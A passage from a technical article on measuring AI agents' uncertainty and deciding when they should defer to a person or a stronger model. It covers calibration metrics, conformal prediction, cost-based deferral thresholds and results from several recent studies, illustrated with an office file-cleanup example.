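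They also hardly moved when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues call this second property sensitivity. It measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On PopQA, one of the four question sets, six of the methods had these average results:

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
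| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood with Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Classifier that also reads the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.10 |

Platt scaling reduced the ECE and left the AUROC unchanged, as expected. Sensitivity fell from 0.20 to 0.04, but this drop may be mostly an artifact. Both new measures depend on the size of the differences between scores, so any conversion that narrows the range of scores will make a method look more robust and less sensitive.

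The classifier that reads only the question reached an AUROC of 0.82 because it could identify hard questions. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based on the exact difficulty of each question, with no information about the answer, had an AUROC of 0.83 and almost perfect calibration.

Plan instability has the same limitation. It is one number for the whole task, so it is equally high whether the agent is about to archive the files or delete them. The share of runs that produced each plan distinguishes them (58% for archiving, 33% for deleting and 8% for compressing), but two plans with equal shares would still get equal confidence, even if only one was right. Xia and colleagues make this point about methods based on agreement, which they left out of the comparison because their own measures already rely on repeated samples. There is therefore no sensitivity figure for instability.

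Low sensitivity also matters for interpreting *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals*, a lending study presented at ICLR 2026. The researchers used a language model's stated uncertainty to decide which of 300 synthetic credit applications went to a human reviewer, and altered the applications in four ways, from weak to adversarial. Stated uncertainty led to 69% fewer flips than simple rules that sent a similar share to review.

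Stable routing is useful to a lender, since applicants with the same finances should not get different treatment because of a detail in the form. But a signal that approves the same bad loans every time is also stable, and a confidence score that barely reacts to anything could also produce few flips. The method uses no correct answers, and the study's stated goal is controllable handoff, not calibration. Its result therefore does not show that the applications sent to review were the ones the model would have judged wrongly.

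### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of options instead of a single probability. The set should contain the right option with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Research papers call this frequency coverage, but "inclusion rate" avoids confusion with the acted-on share and with box coverage. In the common "split" version, the operator follows three steps:

1. Take n past tasks with known right options. Score each right option by how unusual it looked, for instance 1 minus the share of runs that chose it.
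2. Sort the scores. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new task, keep every option with a score no higher than the threshold.

With 19 past tasks, the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose this is 0.70. On the shared drive, archiving scores 0.42, deleting 0.67 and compressing 0.92, so the set contains archiving and deleting. The agent can ask the manager to choose between those two. According to Yin and colleagues, a robot-planning system called KnowNo similarly treats planning as a multiple-choice question and uses conformal prediction to select a subset of the candidate plans.

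The method is attractive because its guarantee holds even if the underlying scores are poorly calibrated. The guarantee requires past and new tasks to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Poor scores lead to large sets. For example, if the agent never proposed the right plan on two of the 19 past tasks, both tasks would score 1, the threshold would be 1, and every option would stay in the set.

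The guarantee is an average over all tasks, so it may not hold for the tasks on which the agent acts instead of deferring. Suppose the inclusion rate is 90% over 100 tasks, and the agent acts on the 60 whose sets contain one option. All ten misses could be among those 60, in which case the agent would be right only 83% of the time when it acted. An operator who wants to know this accuracy has to measure it separately.

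Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied what happens when users reword questions after calibration. They used multiple-choice questions with six options and a target of 90%. In one experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they compared the model's own probabilities with those of a classifier trained on its internal activations. They used each score both for a single wording and averaged over six. The last column shows how many options on average entered or left the set when the question was reworded:

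| Score | Inclusion rate | Options in the set | Options that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, one wording | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Model's probabilities, six wordings | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Trained classifier, one wording | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Trained classifier, six wordings | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement came from the classifier. Averaging its scores over six wordings at the time of use made the sets only 2% smaller, though it reduced the number of options that changed by 16%. With the model's own probabilities, averaging over wordings made the sets less stable and pushed the inclusion rate below the target, so it was not a substitute for a well-trained score.

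Xin and colleagues adapted SPUQ's averaging to conformal prediction and tested it on five benchmarks. The adapted method's inclusion rate was 85% to 88% when they reworded only the new questions, and 90% to 91% when they reworded the calibration questions too. An office would have a similar mismatch between calibration and use if it calibrated on edited requests and then received hurried messages from staff. It should calibrate on requests as people write them, or put both kinds through the same paraphrasing step. Xin and colleagues also prove that their own scores keep the guarantee when only the new questions change, provided that paraphrasing a paraphrase gives the same spread of wordings as paraphrasing the original. Real paraphrasing may not satisfy this condition exactly.

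The experiments used fixed answer options and 3,000 calibration questions per benchmark. An agent's possible plans have no fixed list, so the operator would first have to group them into categories such as archive, delete and compress.

### Confidence and wording in agents

For agents that use tools, the most detailed results on stated confidence come from Rabanser and colleagues. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for their 15 agents. It reports calibration as 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), and prompt robustness as accuracy on paraphrased tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Averaged over the two benchmarks, calibration ranged from 0.36 to 0.93, AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75, and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. Even the agent with the highest AUROC gave many failures higher confidence than successes.

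Accurate agents did not always give confidence scores that separated their successes from their failures. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent, at 79.2%, had the lowest AUROC, 0.57. The least accurate, at 12.9%, had an AUROC of 0.73 but the worst calibration, 0.38. An operator could correct that calibration with a record of past tasks, as in the office example, but no such conversion would fix how the first agent's confidence scores rank its tasks.

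Newer models are catching up on τ-bench. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives GPT-5.5 a calibration of 0.890 and an AUROC of 0.720. Princeton reports 0.728 and 0.567 for GPT-5.2. Prompt robustness rose from 0.872 to 1.000. These figures come from only 26 airline tasks, so the AUROCs are imprecise. Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents were more accurate on this benchmark when they acted only on the tasks they were most confident about. For most models, this was no better than choosing tasks at random.

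Rabanser and colleagues wrote paraphrases that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The effect on accuracy varied more on GAIA than on the airline tasks, with prompt robustness on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. They suggest that a rephrased airline request still leads to one of a few valid tool sequences, while a slightly different reading of a research question can start a different web search. If so, rewording prompts should reveal more differences in behavior on open-ended tasks, but more of those differences may be harmless.

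Agents that cope well with rewording are not noticeably better at recognising their own failures. Across the 15 agents on GAIA, the correlation between prompt robustness and AUROC is about −0.25, which could easily be chance. This correlation compares different agents, but a deferral signal has to compare tasks for a single agent. The experiment included unchanged runs, reworded runs and confidence ratings, so its data could also show whether variation between the reworded runs predicts failure on tasks where the stated confidence is equally high. The published results do not include this test.

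### Choosing and combining signals

The methods differ in what they cost and what the operator needs to use them:

| Signal | Extra cost per task | Access | Labelled data | When tasks or wording change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan instability | Several more plans, such as 5 to 12 | Text only | None to rank tasks, but a few hundred outcomes to estimate probabilities | The conversion to probabilities may fail |
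| Stated confidence | One short question | Text only | Same as for instability | May stay the same even when the answer changes |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities | Same as for instability | Calibration can vary widely between sets of questions |
| Trained predictor | Small, once trained | Often internal activations | Often thousands of outcomes | May fail on unfamiliar tasks |
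| Conformal prediction | Whatever the underlying score costs | Same as the underlying score | Past tasks with known right options | The guarantee may no longer hold |

A trained predictor is the first choice for a company that handles thousands of similar refunds with its own open model, because the company has recorded outcomes and access to the model, and each prediction takes little compute. Instability suits the shared drive better, because the task is rare, the model may be closed, and generating twelve plans is a small burden compared with losing the finance folder. The manager can also see from the plans what the agent is undecided about, while a confidence of 70% doesn't indicate what to ask.

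Combining two signals helps if one separates successes from failures among tasks that look the same to the other. In the office's record, 80 requests had twelve identical plans, and eight of them failed. Suppose the agent was at least 90% confident on 60 of these and three failed, while it was less confident on the other 20 and five failed. The single estimate of 10% would then split into 5% and 25%, and the operator could catch some of the stable errors. With numbers this small, the split needs checking on new tasks. With more data, a logistic regression could combine the signals:

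log[P(failure) / P(success)] = β₀ + β₁ × instability + β₂ × (1 − confidence)

The confidence rating adds nothing if β₂ is close to zero or the AUROC on new tasks does not rise. Mehta found no benefit from this combination, but newer models may do better, at least on tasks like those in τ-bench.

Two signals from one model can also reflect the same mistake, such as a false belief that last night's backup worked. A confidence estimate from a different model, or a simple check of the backup log, would probably add more information than a second score from the same agent.

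Checking the agent's confidence first, and planning repeatedly only when it is low, would save money. If three tasks in ten needed twelve plans and the rest needed one, the average would be 4.3 plans per task instead of twelve. But this would miss cases like the Jay-Z question, where GPT-3 gave its wrong answer a likelihood of 92% and its uncertainty showed only when the question was paraphrased. It is safer to decide by the possible damage, and to plan repeatedly before any action that is hard to undo, however confident the agent is.

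## Setting the threshold and acting on it

Whether the agent should act depends on the estimated risk of failure and on how much harm a failure would do. A 10% risk may be acceptable if a mistake wastes a minute, but not if it destroys the finance folder.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the agent fails at a task, L the loss from a failure, and c the cost of deferring, which includes the person's time and the delay. Acting costs pL on average. If the person always gets the task right, deferring costs c. The agent should therefore defer when

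pL > c, or p > c/L

Lin and colleagues trace this rule to Chow's 1970 paper on classifiers that can decline to answer. The cut-off depends only on the costs, so improving the model does not change it.

If a failure counts as a loss of 100 and a question as a loss of 5, the agent should ask when its risk of failure exceeds 5%. The risk may be higher than that even when the plan is stable. In Mehta's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 13.6% of the questions it handled consistently, so acting on them would lose 13.6 on average, compared with 5 for asking. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, which helps when nobody can put a number on a failure. At a risk of 13.6%, asking is worthwhile if a failure is more than about seven times as bad as the interruption.

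The office's record of 200 past requests, 40 of which failed, shows how the best cut-off changes with the costs. The totals below assume that each question costs 5 and that the manager always answers correctly.

| Defer if at least this many plans differ | Tasks deferred | Failures avoided | Successes interrupted | Total cost if a failure costs 100 | Total cost if a failure costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
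| 0 (always defer) | 200 | 40 | 160 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 120 | 32 | 88 | 1,400 | 800 |
| 3 | 70 | 26 | 44 | 1,750 | 700 |
| 5 | 40 | 17 | 23 | 2,500 | 775 |
| 7 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 2,975 | 800 |
| Never defer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

When the penalty for a failure is 100, the best policy is to defer every time, because even tasks with twelve identical plans fail 10% of the time. Planning twelve times is then pointless, since the agent would defer whatever the result. When the penalty is 25, the cut-off is a 20% failure rate, and the best policy is to defer when three or more plans differ.

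Measuring instability can improve the decision to defer only if the cut-off lies between the failure rates of the most and least stable tasks, here 10% and 73%. If a question costs 5, a failure has to cost between about 7 and 50. An operator can sometimes bring a task into that range by making mistakes less harmful. For example, the 30-day holding folder might reduce the cost of a failure from 100 to 25.

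### A person who can be wrong

Suppose the person fails at the task with probability q. Deferring then costs c + qL, and the agent should defer when

p − q > c/L

If the manager is wrong 10% of the time, the cut-off for the agent's own risk rises from 5% to 15%, so the agent should act on the tasks where its failure rate is 13.6%.

The best tasks to hand over are those where the manager is much less likely to fail than the agent, and these are not always the riskiest. If the agent would fail 12% of the time and the manager 1%, asking lowers the failure rate by eleven percentage points. With rates of 40% and 38%, it gains only two points, which is too little to justify asking. Lin and colleagues describe methods, known as learning to defer, that learn this comparison from data. They add that common ways of training such a system on confidence scores can miss the best policy even with unlimited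 data.

Approving a plan is a weaker check than doing the task. If a reviewer catches a share k of the agent's mistakes, then q = (1 − k)p and the cut-off becomes c/(kL). The cut-off is 10% if the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and asking is never worthwhile if the reviewer approves everything.

The agent can use the same comparison to choose between deferring to a person and deferring to a stronger model. Suppose the agent fails 13.6% of the time, a stronger model costs 0.5 and fails 6% of the time, and a person costs 5 and fails 1% of the time. If a failure costs 100, the expected costs are 13.6 for the agent, 6.5 for the stronger model and 6 for the person, so the person should take over. If a failure costs 20, they are 2.7, 1.7 and 5.2, so the stronger model should take over.

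### Other ways to choose a cut-off

The cost rule needs calibrated risks, which an operator may not have. Other methods require less, but each controls something different:

| Method | What the operator needs | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | Calibrated risks and rough costs | Average total cost | How often the agent interrupts |
| Percentile of clear requests | Examples of clear requests | Interruptions on clear requests | How many failures get through |
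| Target deferral rate | Past runs without outcomes | The recipient's workload | Whether the deferred tasks were risky |
| Conformal prediction | Past tasks with known right options | How often the right option stays in the set | How many questions the agent asks |
| Cap on interrupted successes | Past runs that succeeded | Needless interruptions | How many failures get through |

CLARA's 80th-percentile rule is an example of the percentile method. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) used a target rate, setting the threshold so that a small model would hand an average of five steps per task to a large one. On household tasks, the actual average was only 2.9 to 3.7 when they used perplexity, a score based on token probabilities. They had calibrated on runs of the small model alone, and the large model's actions changed the situations the small model faced later. *Think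 Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) describes this threshold as heuristic and notes that raw uncertainty scores need explicit calibration before they can support a guarantee.

In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold to limit how many successful runs would be interrupted. They took the highest score from each successful past run and placed the threshold so that only a chosen share of these runs, between 5% and 30%, would trigger it.

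In the office's record, a 20% deferral rate and a 15% cap on interrupted successes both lead to deferring when at least five plans differ. If a failure costs 25, this rule has a total cost of 775, close to the best rule's 700. If a failure costs 100, its total cost is two and a half times that of always asking.

### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system, KnowNo, adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold calibrated on 400 scenarios. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the person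 sees them and chooses one or stops the robot.

Because the 400 scenarios are a sample, the operator has to calibrate to a success rate slightly above the target. For an operator who wants to be 99% confident of a success rate of at least 90%, the paper's formula implies calibrating to about 93%.

In a task with ten steps, allowing a 1% error rate at each step can bring the total risk to 10%. KnowNo instead calibrates on whole sequences and scores each one by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step.

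KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Its success-rate guarantee assumes that new tasks resemble the calibration scenarios and that the person always chooses correctly. If the robot asks on 40% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option on 5% of those, the success rate could fall two percentage points below the target.

Prediction sets can also reveal uncertainty when models agree. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) applied them to questions that several models had debated. In 81.9% of the cases where the models finally agreed on a wrong answer, the set contained more than one option, so a person would have reviewed the case. Simple confidence thresholds could catch as many errors, but a set also gives the reviewer specific alternatives.

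### How little a few runs reveal

With k independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a plan's observed share is likely to be from its true share. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no more than

margin = √[ln(2/δ) / (2k)]

Mehta gives the 95% margins for three, ten and twenty runs. The other two columns follow from the binomial distribution:

| Runs | 95% margin | Lowest plausible true share if all runs agree | Average top share when two plans are equally likely |
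|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

A margin of 0.78 is almost useless for estimating a share between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true share, so it gives a wider interval than an exact method, but exact intervals are wide too. An agent that produces the same plan in all ten runs might still choose a different plan in 31% of future runs. Reducing the Hoeffding margin to 0.10 would take 185 runs.

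The last column shows an upward bias. Two equally likely plans each have a true share of 0.50, but one of them must appear at least twice in three runs, so the observed top share averages 0.75. Mehta's proof applies the inequality to a plan fixed in advance, while the agreement score uses whichever plan is most common in the runs. The operator can avoid the bias by using six runs to choose a plan and six new ones to estimate its share. Alternatively, the operator can list the possible plans beforehand and widen the margin to cover all of them. For three plans and twelve runs, the margin grows from 0.39 to 0.45.

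The calculation also assumes that runs are independent. Mehta notes that they would not be if they used tools with a lasting state, such as a database that earlier runs have changed. Rewording causes a similar problem, because two runs from the same paraphrase tend to be more alike than two from different paraphrases.

Small samples make individual decisions erratic. Suppose the agent acts only if at least ten of twelve sampled plans match. On a task where each sampled plan has an 80% chance of being the main plan, the agent would act about 56% of the time, so repeating the test could easily reverse the decision.

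These margins describe how well a few runs reveal the agent's tendencies, not whether the score predicts failure. If the operator always uses the same number of runs, a record of past tasks already includes the sampling noise. Three runs can therefore be useful despite the margin of 0.78, as they were for three of Mehta's four models. Requiring five matching runs instead of three raised GPT-5's accuracy from 88.1% to 90.2% but lowered the share of tasks acted on from 55% to 48%.

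Mehta also compared these agreement rules with a conformal method that set its threshold on 70% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The two approaches had similar accuracy when they acted on similar shares of the questions. Mehta presents this as an advantage for the agreement rule, which needs no calibration set. But without labelled tasks, an operator would not know whether unanimous agreement means a 2% or a 12% risk.

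### Deferring to a stronger model

ReDAct tests deferral during a run. At each step, a small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds the threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues tested this on 400 household tasks in a text environment (ALFWorld) and 200 grid puzzles in which the agent must find a key and open a door (MiniGrid).

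Their most informative comparison is with random deferral, which hands over steps without looking at uncertainty. With Qwen3-80B as the small model, the results were:

| Environment and large model | Success with perplexity | Success with random deferral | Success of the large model alone | Large-model calls, perplexity and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 697 and 892 |
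| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 1,447 and 1,487 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 79.0% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 1,140 and 1,141 |

On MiniGrid, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 85.5% of the time, so random deferral produced 7.5 of the 9.5 points gained. Most of the benefit came from using a better model some of the time, and a smaller part came from choosing when to use it. None of the three gaps between perplexity-guided and random deferral is clearly larger than chance. But Piatrashyn and colleagues report that deferral guided by uncertainty did better in every combination of models and environment, so a real but modest advantage is likely.

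The savings were clearer. Using Qwen3-480B for every step of the household tasks cost $52.44, while the combination guided by perplexity cost about $15.40 and succeeded almost as often.

However, most deferrals on the household tasks came late, because the small model became more uncertain as it went further down a bad path. A late warning can still rescue a search for a mug, but it would be of little use to an office agent that had already deleted the files.

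ReDAct also provides some evidence against signals based on repeated sampling. Piatrashyn and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 household steps as useful or not, then tested how well 15 uncertainty measures identified the steps that were not useful. Mean token entropy, which needs only one generation, had an AUROC of 0.710, while measures that compared several sampled actions ranged from 0.545 to 0.671. If a model exposes token probabilities, resampling a single action therefore doesn't seem worth the extra computation. The test did not cover whole plans or reworded requests, and the labels came from another model's judgement of each step, not from the final outcome.

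### Where help changes the outcome

When the helper can make mistakes, the value of deferring depends on p − q, where p is the risk of failure without help and q is the risk with it. Most uncertainty signals estimate only p. Lin and colleagues point out that two runs can be equally likely to fail even though a quick question would prevent one failure but come too late to prevent the other.

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues measured the effect of help directly. They collected 1,864 runs of agents based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B doing programming tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), household tasks and online shopping. For every step except the last in each run, they replayed the run up to that step, intervened, and let the agent finish. They tried four interventions, which required about 82,000 continuations: a reflection by the agent's own model, feedback from a critic, an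 action chosen by a stronger model, and advice based on past failures.

A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures identified failed AppWorld runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. The same measures were poor at showing where to intervene. Within each failed run, Li and colleagues ranked the steps by uncertainty and by how much the advice helped. Even for the best measure, the median correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. That measure, the model's own estimate of whether its step was correct, was among the weakest at identifying Gemma's failed runs.

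The first mistake was also not a good guide to when to help. In runs that help could rescue, a judge usually placed the first wrong step in the last third of the run, while help worked best around the middle.

Interventions also damaged runs that would have succeeded. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. These runs already had the maximum score, so ordinary variation between replays could only lower it and probably explains part of the drop.

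Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of help at each step, and used their cap on interrupted successes to decide whether to intervene at all. This raised scores over no intervention in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average. Intervening in every run lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points. ReDAct's trigger changed AppWorld scores by between −1.2 and +0.5 points in the same study, but raised Qwen's success rate on household tasks from 52.5% to as much as 69.4%.

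The study did not test plan instability because it left out sampling-based signals, which require several generations at every step. The help came only from models, none of which could find out what a user had meant. Asking the manager about a retention policy may work better than asking a model that has not seen the policy either. An operator could test this on past tasks by comparing the agent's results with and without the manager's answer, separately for stable and unstable plans.

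### Separating unclear requests from other uncertainty

The manager can clarify a request but probably cannot help with a difficult database command. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore had agents give separate scores at each step for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. The uncertainty score is 0 if the request has one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if this score is 0.5 or higher.

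Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, and removed details such as the colour of a shirt or the object to move from half of the tasks. The main measure was F1, which is high when an agent asks about most of the unclear requests and few of the clear ones. F1 averaged 0.68 on the household tasks, compared with 0.39 for agents that gave a single confidence score. It averaged 0.46 on the shopping tasks, compared with 0.18.

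These gains look smaller next to an agent that always asks, which has an F1 of 0.67 when half of all requests are unclear. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, because always asking is right only 50% of the time. The new method's accuracy averaged 68% on the household tasks but 49% on the shopping tasks, no better than always asking.

The best threshold also varied by model. On the household tasks, raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 from 0.71 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.74 to 0.07. Average task success across all benchmarks was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the new method, possibly because asking for the extra number distracts the agent.

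Repeated planning can also separate the two causes. Matsnev mentions an existing technique of writing several clarified versions of a request and comparing the results. For the shared drive, the agent could plan six times with "you may delete old files" added to the request and six times with "keep every file". If all six plans match within each version but differ between versions, the request is unclear and the manager should settle it. If the plans still vary widely within each version, the agent probably needs a stronger model. If a missing fact is on record, such as the state of last night's backup, the agent should check the record instead of asking.

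Once the agent decides to ask, it should choose the question whose answer would narrow down the user's intent the most. Lin and colleagues measure this by expected information gain, the average drop in entropy after the answer. Suppose the split of seven, four and one reflected how likely the manager was to want each plan. Asking whether to delete the files would then provide 0.92 bits and asking whether to compress them 0.41 bits, while asking which folder to start with would provide none. Information gain doesn't account for the stakes, so the agent should also prioritize questions about irreversible actions.

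### A deferral procedure

A threshold has no effect if the agent carries on after crossing it. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions could make agents stop, using 12 models and 144 risky tasks with incomplete instructions and simulated tools. Telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Listing the situations in which they must quit, such as when they could not rule out negative consequences, raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

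The effect depended heavily on the model. With the explicit list, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, GPT-5 12% and Llama 3.1 8B less than 1%. Because models differ this much, enforcing the threshold in the software that runs the agent's tools is safer than relying on the model to follow it. The small loss of helpfulness may not carry over to everyday work, because every task had incomplete instructions and the study could not show how often agents would abandon tasks with clear ones.

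For the shared drive, a complete procedure could look like this:

1. **Run the cheap checks.** The software looks for tools that are hard to undo, missing critical arguments and a failed backup. If every action the agent can take is easy to undo, it goes ahead without repeated planning.
2. **Plan without executing.** The agent works from a saved snapshot with read-only access and writes four plans. If they disagree about a critical action, it stops there. Otherwise it continues to twelve.
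3. **Choose a response.** The software scores the plans and applies the cost rule. The agent then acts, switches to a safer plan or defers.
4. **Check again before any irreversible step.** The agent repeats the test with everything it has learned so far.
5. **Log the outcome.** The record includes the plans, the decision, any answer from the manager and the final result.

Stopping early in step 2 saves computation. If the agent deletes files in a third of its plans, four plans have a 79% chance of including at least one that does and one that doesn't. But tasks that stop after four plans need their own calibration. *From Debate to Decision* similarly warns that its conformal guarantee no longer holds if the system stops as soon as the result looks clear.

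Step 4 depends on how long the agent should wait before asking. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats a similar choice, when a weaker model should hand over to a stronger one, as an optimal-stopping problem. At each point, the system compares handing over now with continuing and learning more. On the shared drive, the agent should list the files before asking, because listing them is harmless and might turn up the retention policy. Once it is about to delete files, it has nothing to gain by waiting longer to ask.

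A useful message to the manager would say what varied and what has already happened:

> The agent hasn't moved any files yet. Of twelve trial plans, seven archive the 30 old files, four delete them and one compresses them. In earlier tests, plans to delete files were most common when no retention policy was available. Does a retention policy apply to these files? If you don't reply by noon on Friday, the agent will archive them, which you can reverse.

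The message contains one question and a safe default, so work can continue if the manager is too busy to reply. The counts could make the most common plan look like a recommendation. If managers tend to accept that plan without thinking, the operator could leave out the counts and list the options from easiest to hardest to undo.

When the agent defers, the log does not show whether it would have failed. The operator can find out by running the agent's preferred plan on a copy of the drive and comparing the result with what the manager wanted. A person should also check a random sample of the tasks on which the agent acted, because errors that persist under perturbation produce no warning. If the cut-off is a 5% failure rate, the operator needs 59 checked tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below it. The count has to start again whenever the model, tools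 or instructions change.
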